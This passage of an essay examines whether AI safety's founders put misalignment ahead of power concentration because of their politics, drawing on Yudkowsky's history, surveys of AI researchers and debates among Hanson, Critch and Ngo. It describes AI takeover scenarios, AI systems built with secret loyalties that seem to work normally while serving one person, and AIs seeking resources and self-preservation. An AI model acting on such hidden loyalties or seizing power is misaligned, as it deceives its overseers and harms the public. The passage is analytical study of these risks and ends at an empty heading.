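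The total risk has still fallen from 60 per cent to 28 per cent, so alignment research was well worth doing, but power concentration is now the larger danger. With these assumptions, that happens once the chance of obedience passes about 83 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports putting misalignment first only while alignment is likely to fail. He has always thought failure likely, but someone more hopeful about alignment could accept all his reasoning and still put power concentration first.

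The argument also assumes that only a superintelligence is worth worrying about. A general planning a coup needs machines that follow orders for a few weeks, and a secret police force needs software that can read everyone's messages. Less capable systems may do both reliably before anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. Waiting for alignment is also risky because legislatures and courts are slow. If researchers wait until an AI obeys to consider who may command it, they may have months to do work that takes years.

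Some work helps prevent both AI takeover and people using AI to seize power, so it matters less which danger ranks first. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, describes "secret loyalties", in which an AI appears to work normally while serving a particular person. Audits for hidden goals could find these loyalties as well as goals nobody intended. 80,000 Hours still ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem, partly because some of the conditions that would let a misaligned AI seize power would also let people seize it.

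### Treaties and the test of convenience

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky's conclusions were convenient for him in Worsnip's sense. If the greatest danger was a technical mistake, a small private institute could prevent it without government help, and he worked for the only institute trying. In his 2008 chapter he preferred strategies that needed only a local group of able people to ones that needed everyone in the world to cooperate. He said in a 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he could think of no law that would delay AI for long.

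Yudkowsky then gave up on the private solution. According to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he published an article in *Time* in 2023 calling for international agreements and a total halt to the most advanced AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argued for a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. They suggested making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they were willing to have governments use force to uphold the treaty.

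A libertarian would have to be very frightened to want this, because it requires the kind of government control over technology that Yudkowsky planned to evade in 2000. Caplan ends his chapter by warning that fear of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government. People who choose beliefs for convenience don't usually adopt ones they have spent twenty years arguing against.

This is good evidence that Yudkowsky's libertarianism isn't what keeps him afraid of misalignment now. It is weaker evidence about 2002, when the belief was much less politically inconvenient for him. A person can adopt an opinion partly because it suits them and keep it later for better reasons, or because they have become famous for it. But Yudkowsky remembered that the break of 2002 lost him a lot of status among people trying to build AI, because he had to tell donors and rivals that he wasn't ready to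 write any code.

### The later work on seizures of power

People in the field worried about concentrated power well before anyone specialized in it. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, told Elon Musk in an email that the company structure he wanted could give him absolute control of AGI, and reminded him that they had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance, from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, listed lasting totalitarianism among the extreme risks. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could let a regime preserve its values for millions of years, because copies of an AI, unlike human successors, need not drift from the founder's aims.

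The fullest treatment came in April 2025, when Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* through Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They identified three things that would make a coup easier. Leaders might deploy AI systems openly loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone inside a company might build secret loyalties into an AI, which could then pass them on to the systems it helped design. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. Their proposed defences included training AIs to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and making sure that no single official or executive controls the strongest systems.

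Davidson, Hadshar and Finnveden were already working on AI risk before they did this work. In 2023, Davidson wrote a long report on how suddenly AI might come to do all human mental work, and Hadshar reviewed the evidence for catastrophe from misaligned AI. Finnveden had been writing about permanent regimes since at least 2022. As far as their publications show, they changed what they worked on without changing their politics. If the work had come from newcomers with different politics, it would support the view that the founders' politics had held it back.

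By 2025 millions of people were using AI systems that mostly followed instructions, and several companies openly planned to have AI take over their research. People could now picture kinds of powerful AI other than a disobedient superintelligence. The arithmetic above would lead researchers of any politics to take power concentration more seriously as obedience came to look more likely.

Politics outside the field had also changed, which makes the dates harder to interpret. The report came out three months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency with Musk, who owned an AI company, working in his administration. On the comfort version of the political explanation, worry about power should rise when people in the field stop trusting those who hold it. Finnveden's 2022 paper and the OpenAI email came before Trump's return, so it can't have caused them, but the email is an example of people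 discovering the danger when a particular man was about to get control.

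## Communities with other politics

The closest available test of whether the founders' politics made them fear misalignment is to look at other people, since nobody can rerun the founders' lives with different politics. If politics caused the priority, most people who share the founders' politics should fear misalignment, and most people who don't share them should not. A single libertarian without the fear and a single socialist with it are enough to show that libertarianism is neither sufficient nor necessary to produce it.

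People's own words are the safest guide to their politics, because both sides of this dispute use political labels as insults. But several of the best-known figures have never labeled themselves.

### Libertarians and transhumanists who are unafraid

Max More, a leading Extropian, opposed a pause in AI training, which is evidence against the claim that Extropian politics made people fear AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More called this "a terrible idea". According to *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023), he argued that people have wrongly predicted global disasters for centuries, that China and Russia would probably ignore a pause, and that a pause would delay medical research.

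More also doubted that a superintelligence would harm people. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by doing what they do best and buying the rest from others. Even if that failed, he thought no single AI could take over, because there would probably be many with conflicting goals.

The first argument is weak. Comparative advantage means that both sides do better with trade than without it, but the stronger side may still prefer taking to trading. Farmers, for example, gave up most of their horses once tractors were cheaper than feed. The second argument resembles the article on decentralised coordination in *The Extropian Principles*. More trusts competition to restrain machines, much as he trusted it in 1996 to restrain Microsoft. His politics seem to have made him less afraid of AI.

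More does favour some precautions, such as keeping powerful AI away from dangerous systems. Another futurist, Wood (2023), complained in *The rise of AI* that a later essay by More left humanity only a choice between stopping advanced AI and rushing to get its benefits.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is more dismissive. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone "a profound category error". He argued that evolution gave animals the drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a program doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program pursues a win, and the worry about misalignment is that a far more capable system might pursue something nobody wanted just as hard.

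Andreessen recommends the free-market writers Henry Hazlitt and Frédéric Bastiat, and he responds to the fear that the owners of AI will take all the wealth by saying that Karl Marx "was wrong then, and he's wrong now". He argues that owners make the most money by selling to everybody, so competition will spread AI's benefits. According to the libertarian version of the political explanation, the founders have the same attitude to companies, but Andreessen holds it without fearing misalignment.

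Marc Andreessen fears concentrated power when governments are involved. In his a16z essay he warned that rules about what AI may say could lead to an authoritarian alliance of government, companies and universities. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI and spread its methods of controlling people worldwide. So a supporter of free markets who rejects misalignment as a risk has put a form of power concentration first, which confirms that libertarian politics can lead people to prioritize either misalignment or power concentration.

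Andreessen also tried to debunk his opponents. He compared them to the "Baptists and bootleggers" who supported Prohibition, the first from conviction and the second because they sold illegal alcohol. He suspected that people whose salaries depend on alarm about AI were often bootleggers, and called the rest a cult. The same reasoning applies to him, since his firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if governments restricted them. These investments also make him a poor test of whether politics explains views on AI risk, because either they or his politics could explain his calm.

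Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation, and Andreessen is probably the best known of them. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a later manifesto of his with texts from DAIR and from Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper connects accelerationism with Silicon Valley's libertarianism, while the MIRI text calls for worldwide regulation and an "off switch" for AI development. The paper uses only one text for each group, so it can't show what most members think. In these texts, though, "libertarian" describes the accelerationists, who dismiss misalignment, much better than it describes MIRI, which made the problem famous.

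Reason (2023), a magazine with the motto "Free Minds and Free Markets", has no obvious financial stake in AI and also rejected the pause. It objected that the letter demanded almost perfect foresight, which people are very bad at, especially about apocalypses. For example, some people predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s, which did not happen.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books made the singularity famous, is a less clear case. In *Statement from Ray Kurzweil* (2023), he declined to sign the pause letter because its criterion was vague and those who complied might fall behind those who didn't. But in *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), he accepted that people need to work on keeping AI aligned with human wellbeing, and that they won't understand most of a superintelligence's decisions. He was "cautiously optimistic", partly because each step towards superintelligence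 has to find buyers. This is reassuring only if buyers can tell when something is wrong. Kurzweil isn't a plain libertarian either, since he welcomed the European Union's AI Act. He also wanted AI's powers to be "broadly distributed".

In January 2026 four old members of the Extropians' list debated AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account by a transhumanist who sides with the optimists, places Yudkowsky on one side and More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg largely on the other. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty that would have America and China ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. More answered that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AI could help. The others preferred several imperfect layers of protection to Yudkowsky's demand for near-perfect safety.

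These four had read the same messages in the same years and had the same hopes for technology, so something else must explain why only Yudkowsky reached his conclusion. It could be the arguments about optimisation that changed his mind around 2002, his temperament, or the fact that he has worked on the problem for most of his life.

Lincoln Cannon, who summarised More's essay, is a Mormon transhumanist who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger. Unusually, he also ranks two sources of risk, attributing some of it to powerful AI that is aligned with human intelligence and most of it to AI that isn't. Yet he opposes a moratorium and wants to decentralise power. He says he learned the ranking from Yudkowsky and people like him, so his view illustrates the founders' influence and gives the ranking little independent support.

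### Socialists, nationalists and others who are afraid

Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest example on the left. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He told Fortune (2023) that he was a "socialist" who objected to "private ownership of the media and of the means of computation". He thought Google was behaving as responsibly as a company could under capitalism, but pointed out that it is legally obliged to serve its shareholders. He also distrusted the American defence department, which he expected to see itself as the only safe owner of AI.

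Hinton nevertheless fears that AI will escape human control. *Whose Safety?* quotes him telling Rolling Stone that this is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. So a socialist can completely reject the libertarian view of companies and still find the case for worrying about misalignment convincing. Hinton's remarks to Fortune suggest that he also takes power concentration seriously, but neither set of remarks shows whether he would rank it above or below misalignment.

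Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, began warning about loss of control in 2023. He hasn't labelled his politics as clearly as Hinton has. In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed that nonprofit laboratories in several democracies work on defences against dangerous AI, partly to keep any one government or company from controlling them. A libertarian could support some of this, but Bengio plainly doesn't expect the market to distribute power safely.

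Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has compared companies that maximise profit to machines with badly chosen goals. The comparison suggests that his politics differ from Andreessen's, but it's too little evidence to classify them. His concern about AI goes back further than Hinton's or Bengio's. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* mentions a warning he gave in 2014 with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, and the first edition of his textbook, published in 1995, had a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded.

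Since October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" for AI development. For example, no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or act to unduly increase its own power. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu.

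These scientists work in China, a one-party state whose government is heavily involved in technology, so Californian libertarianism is unlikely to have shaped their careers. Their own politics are harder to determine, since they have strong reasons not to discuss them in public. Their signatures are good evidence that they take misalignment seriously. But signing a warning about a government using AI to keep itself in power would be risky for them, so their silence about dictatorship doesn't show how they rank the two dangers.

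The most politically mixed group of signatories backed a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang signed it. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who has called himself an "economic nationalist".

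Bannon is an awkward case for the transhumanist version of the political explanation, which predicts that people without transhumanist hopes will seldom become alarmed on their own. His programme has a "transhumanism editor" whose job is mainly to attack transhumanism, and hostility to the founders' hopes seems to be part of why people on the programme fear superintelligence. But Bannon didn't think of the danger on his own. The statement also listed lost jobs, freedom and dignity alongside extinction, so people could sign it without making misalignment their main concern, or even without believing in it.

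### What the comparison can show

Some people on the left are unconvinced by concerns about misalignment. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, DAIR rejects market-driven values in its statement of research philosophy and calls for power and resources to go to marginalised communities. It wants to prevent harms that AI already causes. An AI researcher expresses similar doubts, without revealing any politics, in *Existential Risk*, a letter on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. The researcher lists concentration of power among AI's real risks but can't see how AI could lead to extinction.

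| Stated politics | Takes misalignment seriously | Rejects it or discounts it heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian or transhumanist | Yudkowsky, Cannon | More, Andreessen, Reason |
| Other | Hinton, Bannon | DAIR |
| Unclear | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang | The writer of *Existential Risk* |

Kurzweil belongs somewhere between the two columns. All four cells in the first two rows have someone in them, so neither libertarian nor transhumanist politics is necessary or sufficient for a person to fear misalignment.

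Politics could still have a large effect. If 30 in every 100 libertarians who think about superintelligence came to fear it, and only 5 in every 100 other people did, libertarians would be six times as likely to be afraid, yet both groups would include people who fear it and people who don't. The table can't show the real proportions because it lists people who are famous for their opinions about AI. To find them, someone would have to sample each political group without first knowing what its members thought about AI.

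The cases partly support the libertarian version. As it predicted, Andreessen is relaxed about large AI companies and Hinton is worried about them. Politics probably affects how dangerous people think a powerful company is, which is half of the ranking the critics want to explain. Politics explains the other half, the fear of misalignment, much less well.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey of AI researchers avoids some of the problems of relying on famous names. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers that Katja Grace and colleagues collected in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. The founders hadn't recruited these researchers, and most of them worked on ordinary technical problems.

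The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 per cent. Others were asked about the chance of this happening specifically because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. The wording of the question made a large difference, and the researchers evidently had no settled figure in mind. But few of them agreed with Andreessen that the idea is simply a confusion. After reading a description of the problem of giving AI the right goals, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field.

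The survey also covered both threats in dispute. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three per cent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and fewer did so for a powerful AI whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe. Ordinary AI researchers in 2023 therefore ranked the two threats in roughly the opposite order to the AI safety field.

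This survey is some of the best evidence that understanding the technology doesn't by itself lead people to the founders' ranking. It doesn't show that the founders were wrong. A dictator who uses AI to watch dissidents is already a familiar problem, whereas the misalignment scenario was explicitly a catastrophe. Someone could worry more about the dictator over thirty years because that scenario is more likely, and still think misalignment is the greater threat to humanity's survival. The survey also didn't ask about respondents' politics, so it can't show that politics explains the difference in rankings.

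Grace and colleagues received replies from only about 15 per cent of the researchers they approached. The founders didn't choose the respondents, but people close to the founders wrote the questions. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, began as a project connected with Yudkowsky's institute. The survey also dates from 2023, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now.

In a smaller survey published in 2025, Severin Field tested how well 111 AI experts knew AI safety arguments. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to pursue things like resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Studying the arguments may persuade people, but those who are already worried are also more likely to study them.

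### Safety and ethics research at AI conferences

The AI ethics community, which studies harms such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and unaccountable decisions, looks like a natural comparison for AI safety. Its researchers study the same technology, and many of its leading figures are on the left. Two recent studies compare it with AI safety using published papers.

For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. One AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and a second looked more closely at those that might concern safety or ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

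Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, 6 of them in passing, and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Nearly 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and about 1 per cent studied people.

Silva and Oduro checked their results by having a different AI model classify samples of the papers. The two models agreed well about which papers concerned safety or ethics at all and which named Black communities. They agreed less well about whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. When the models disagreed on any label, one of the researchers read the abstract and sided with the original classification in 96 of 131 cases.

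The definition of safety matters more than these errors. The researchers told the model to classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so a paper on racial bias would seldom count as safety. They acknowledge that this makes part of the result true by construction, and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the classification. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it. The other two are better. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in the language of safety, and 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 per cent of all the papers.

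Silva and Oduro measured what safety papers are about and then inferred why. They argue that the neglect of racism is "not an accident" but a feature of the field's intellectual roots, which they trace to eugenics using the TESCREAL argument. They didn't measure the influence of those roots. To test the inference, they would have had to find out which authors had links to the founders' community and whether those authors ignored race more than other safety researchers did. Without that comparison, the results fit other explanations equally well. Engineers who test language models on benchmarks may leave race out because of their training, or because their employers want something else.

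Some of the figures are evidence against the inference. The safety research closest to Yudkowsky's own is "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason. It accounted for about 6 of the 34 safety papers in 2020 and about 8 of the 1,282 in 2025. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well, all of which companies that sell chatbots need to do. Another 28 papers were about control, deception by AIs, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. If the founders' ideas had determined what the field published, those topics should have been much more common. But much of the work on them appears in preprints and on company websites, which the study left out.

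The study is about race, so it bears only indirectly on power concentration. But only 27 of its 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about surveillance and policing, and no category in either field covered seizures of power. If libertarianism kept AI safety from studying how someone might use AI to rule, ethics researchers should have studied it much more, but at these conferences they didn't. Technical conferences may be the wrong place to look for work on constitutions and coups, but that would also excuse the safety researchers.

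The other study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), is about who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller searched twelve conferences for papers using the vocabulary of AI safety or AI ethics, kept 6,442, and drew a network linking researchers who had written papers together. About 83 per cent of the links joined people from the same field. A few people connected the two fields, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between them.

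Roytburg and Miller compared this network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels or links at random, and the real one was clearly more divided. But any two specialities would pass that test. Computer vision researchers, for example, mostly write with each other, and nobody attributes that to politics. A better comparison would have been with other pairs of specialities in AI. The 83 per cent figure also makes the division look more complete than it is, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

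The two studies also define safety differently. Silva and Oduro's collection includes some of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, but Silva and Oduro classified only 27 per cent of these as safety. They classified most of the rest as research on reliability or general machine learning. Anyone who uses these studies to describe "the field" therefore has to specify which definition of safety they are using.

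Even with perfect data, ethics would be a poor comparison community, because its members differ from safety researchers in many ways at once. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and safety to problems of control theory. Ethics researchers tend to prioritize the worst off, while safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future people. The most important difference is that ethics researchers think an AI beyond human control is very unlikely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. That estimate alone could explain why they don't work on misalignment, and the comparison was supposed to show whether politics influenced the estimate.

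### Why the agreement isn't independent

The views of Hinton, Bengio and Russell would be stronger evidence if they had never heard of Yudkowsky or Bostrom. In The New Yorker's interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". Bengio has written that he knew Russell's 2019 book on the subject for years before he took its warning to heart. Russell's textbook cited Yudkowsky by its third edition. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Chinese in 2015. The organisations behind the international dialogues and the 2025 statement also had ties to the AI safety field. Only Turing, Wiener and Good took up the problem before the field's founders did.

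Someone can read an argument and still judge it independently. Hinton says he changed his mind partly because his own research persuaded him that digital minds have an advantage over brains, since thousands of copies can share whatever one of them learns. That idea didn't come from the Extropians. His other main argument, that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain more control, was already familiar from Bostrom and others.

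Agreement between experts can be weaker evidence when one has influenced the other. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to judge misalignment the larger risk when it is than when it isn't. Starting from even odds, that judgement makes the odds 4 to 1. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same conclusion independently would raise them to 16 to 1. But if the second expert had read the first one's case, and would accept it 90 per cent of the time if the conclusion were true and 60 per cent if it were false, their agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving 6 to 1. If the second expert simply deferred to the first, the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

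People with other politics who accept the arguments for AI safety's priorities weaken the political explanation, even if they first met the arguments in Yudkowsky's writing. Reading him doesn't make people libertarians, so if socialists and Chinese computer scientists find his arguments convincing, the arguments' appeal doesn't depend on libertarian politics.

Readers may, however, have inherited the ranking of misalignment above power concentration without judging it. By the time Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, the founders' circle had spent two decades developing the case for misalignment, and hardly anyone had done the same for power concentration. A newcomer could judge the case for misalignment fairly and still rank misalignment higher only because the other case was less developed. If politics caused that imbalance, it could have influenced the priorities of people who never shared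 those politics.

People also choose their communities. A left-wing student who becomes convinced that misalignment is the greater danger will probably go into AI safety, and a libertarian who decides that the danger is nonsense may join an AI company. After a few years, each group's remaining members agree with one another more than its original members did. It can then look as if politics determined what people think about AI, even if politics mainly determined which friends and employers they were comfortable with.

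### What an adequate comparison would need

An adequate comparison community would have as much technical skill as the founders' circle and would have thought about advanced AI for years without first reading the founders' work. Its members would have stated their politics before ranking the dangers, and would have considered both misalignment and power concentration. They would also have come together for reasons unrelated to their opinions about AI, such as working in the same university department.

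Wiener comes closest, but he was one person. A historian might find a larger group among the Soviet or Chinese computer scientists of the 1960s to 1980s, though censorship would make it hard to learn what they thought about the state.

It's probably too late to find such a group among today's AI researchers, because nearly all of them have heard the argument about misalignment in some form. An experiment could still test whether politics affects how people respond to it. Researchers could ask several hundred computer science students in different countries about their politics. Some weeks later, they could give the students cases for the two threats, equal in length and quality and in random order, and ask them to rank the threats. If libertarian students put misalignment first much more often than socialists did, that would support the libertarian version. If both groups gave similar rankings,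 its defenders would have to argue that politics affected which case the founders developed, but not how convincing people find it.

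## Disagreement inside the field and surveys of its politics

People who work in AI safety have read the same arguments and often know each other, so they differ from one another in fewer ways than from AI ethicists or Chinese computer scientists. If politics determines which danger they put first, those who reject the field's ranking of dangers should have different politics from those who accept it. If both sides have the same politics, something else must divide them. Comparing their politics can miss the influence of an assumption that everyone in the field shares, which can't explain why members disagree but may explain why they all began with the same views.

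### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AI takeover

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, where Caplan also teaches, and was active among the Extropians in the 1990s. He and Yudkowsky both trusted markets more than governments. They shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they argued for several weeks in late 2008 about whether a single AI could take over the world.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and might outgrow all human control in weeks or hours. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees' brains and have much the same structure, but only humans build rockets. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in design could make an AI enormously more powerful, and that a small team might find such a change before anyone else.

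Hanson expected explosive change too. He estimated that the world economy had doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, and that after another such shift it might double every few weeks. But he thought growth came from many small discoveries, which people sell, copy and steal. A firm that kept its AI to itself would have to make all those discoveries alone, and would fall behind firms that traded. He therefore expected many competing machines, probably beginning with copies of human brains running on computers. He thought law and property could keep the peace among them, as they do among people with different values.

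He also worried about how Yudkowsky's picture would affect people who believed it. Anyone who thinks the first group to build a superintelligence will win everything has a reason to treat every rival as an enemy.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether power would concentrate in a machine. Faith in competition made Hanson calmer, as it did More. Yudkowsky had similar politics and wasn't reassured, so politics can't explain why they disagreed. Nor did they disagree because Hanson lacked technical knowledge, since he had done AI research at Lockheed and NASA before becoming an economist. More likely, each man reasoned from the examples he knew best, which were economic history for Hanson and theories of the mind for Yudkowsky.

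Paul Christiano, one of the most influential alignment researchers of the following decade, moved closer to Hanson's view. In 2018 he argued that AI would improve gradually, and in 2019 he described how people might lose control of it little by little. He still treated misalignment as the main danger. Prioritising misalignment therefore doesn't depend on expecting the sudden takeover that was central to Yudkowsky's case.

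### Critch's argument that alignment is not enough

Andrew Critch, a mathematician, worked at Yudkowsky's institute before joining Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In November 2020 he argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, that getting one AI to do what one user wants would not be enough to keep humanity safe. Companies already had commercial reasons to solve that problem, he wrote, while the problems that arise when many people share an AI or many AIs deal with each other were neglected. He rated research on fairness, accountability and collective decisions above research on teaching an AI one person's preferences.

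Critch also objected to the hope that a careful group would build an obedient AI first and use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He described this as "aiming to take over the world in the name of making it safer".

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, replied that there were two problems, aligning an AI with its user and aligning AI with society as a whole. If people solved only the first, a small minority might gain absolute power. Which problem to work on depends on how fast each will be solved without extra help, how hard each is, whether one has to wait for the other, and how bad rule by a minority would be for everyone else. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that the social problem should come first.

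Contrary to the libertarian version of the political explanation, she leaned towards the field's usual order even though she saw companies as a threat. She thought that if many AIs of similar power came into use, a free market would let corporations and governments turn their capital into power until the rest of the population became irrelevant. She believed only regulation could prevent this, and she compared the rules she had in mind to the state's monopoly on violence.

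Another researcher asked how technical work on social alignment would help, and why a group with far more power than everyone else would use a method for sharing it. This objection is a reason for technical researchers to leave power concentration alone even if they fear it, because they may have no tools that would affect it. Kosoy answered that an AI could collect everyone's wishes and combine them fairly, though politicians would still have to adopt it.

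In a 2021 follow-up post, Critch imagined companies run by AI that trade more and more with each other, each doing well by its own standards, until together they use up resources that people need to live. He said failures of this kind accounted for most of the probability he assigned to AI causing human extinction. His dissent shows that people with the same training and friends could reject the field's focus on single systems, but he is only partly an example of someone who put power concentration first, because his main worry didn't involve anyone taking power. He gave technical and economic reasons for his view, and no argument in the exchange depended on anyone's politics.

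### Ngo on power and motivated reasoning

Richard Ngo, who had worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and was then at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He meant that it tends to do things that increase its power, such as raising money, seeking influence in governments and companies, and recruiting students. He didn't mean that its members were selfish.

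Ngo thought AI safety did this more than most other causes. Its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short, and concentrate on recruiting an elite with similar motives. He attributed this way of recruiting partly to a "founder effect", a term from biology for a small founding group passing its peculiarities on to a whole population. This is close to the political explanation, but he says the founders passed on a way of recruiting people, not a belief about markets.

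Ngo expected outsiders to resist any group that seemed to be gathering power. He recommended work on preventing power from becoming too concentrated, partly because outsiders would find it less threatening. A later reviewer on LessWrong accepted Ngo's facts but did not find the post useful as advice. The reviewer thought that even if researchers behaved cooperatively, American politics would polarise any issue as prominent as AI unless the country changed its electoral system.

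In a talk he published in 2025, Ngo divided people who worry about AI into two camps. One fears anarchy, in which AI lets small groups do enormous damage, for example with biological weapons, and wants central control. Ngo associated this camp with Democrats and East Coast elites. The other fears that a few people or AIs will control everything, and wants to spread power out. He associated it with Republicans, the West Coast and Elon Musk. He guessed that most of his audience of effective altruists leaned towards the first camp, and said that he leaned towards the second.

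Ngo's division doesn't match the one between misalignment and power concentration. A misaligned AI that seizes control concentrates power in itself, and Ngo said that people in either of his camps could worry about humans or machines. But his own position doesn't fit the libertarian version well, since it predicts that critics like him will be less libertarian than their colleagues. Ngo complained in the same talk that "bureaucracy is eating the world", and before the 2024 election he argued publicly that a Republican victory would probably be better. Distrust of the state seems to have made him more worried about concentrated power.

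Commenters objected that Ngo had omitted much of the left. One pointed to the left's long campaign against the unaccountable power of technology companies, and another reported that nearly every left-leaning forum they read was worried about AI companies. Ngo accepted the point about corporate power, but replied that people inside government find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. Both sides agreed, in effect, that politics influences whose power people fear.

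Ngo's longest criticism is *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers helped speed up AI. Researchers used to say that they would advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities. Ngo argues that, in practice, people could defend almost any work at an AI company this way. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who had joined for safety reasons helped build larger language models and train them on human feedback, which made them useful as chatbots.

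One common defence of rapid AI progress concerned "overhang", the idea that if computer hardware accumulates while AI research stands still, a later breakthrough could take effect dangerously fast. On this view, rapid progress now would make later progress smoother. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument to Ngo, who believed him until hearing that Altman was planning to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would make an overhang larger. Ngo noticed that researchers kept finding reasons to speed up whichever part of AI they were working on, while assuming that something else would limit overall progress.

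He attributes this to motivated reasoning and fear of criticising powerful people. He includes himself, writing that closeness to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also discovered that he had once downvoted, for fear of alienating OpenAI, a post urging the community to criticise AI companies.

If Ngo is right, researchers had a reason to neglect corporate power that had little to do with libertarian beliefs. A researcher can work on misalignment alongside a company's staff, but studying how its chief executive might seize a country is likely to be awkward at work. This resembles the comfort version of the political explanation, and Ngo wrote his harshest criticism after leaving OpenAI. But his account can't explain the original ranking, because Yudkowsky put misalignment first years before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky's institute later kept its distance from the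 companies and still put misalignment first.

Ngo's history also shows the risk of inferring motives from behaviour. He accused Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, of being unwilling to hold back a paper that sped up AI, but withdrew the accusation when he received more evidence. He also treats it as a sign of insincerity that researchers called language models safer than systems trained by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards), then used reinforcement to improve those models. The researchers may have sincerely thought that adding a little reinforcement to a language model was safer than relying on reinforcement from the start.

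Commenters disputed what Ngo asked of people more than the history he told. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems of many AIs, said that in early 2023 his group had seen ways to make language models more capable and had not pursued them. He said the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, while researchers who resigned from a company in protest became famous for their integrity and those who had never joined one went unnoticed. Kulveit added that Ngo's audience came partly from his years at DeepMind and OpenAI. Another commenter answered that no salary was worth helping to kill everyone. Kulveit replied that people seldom see the choice that way, because their beliefs shift until the rewarding option looks harmless.

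### What the surveys found

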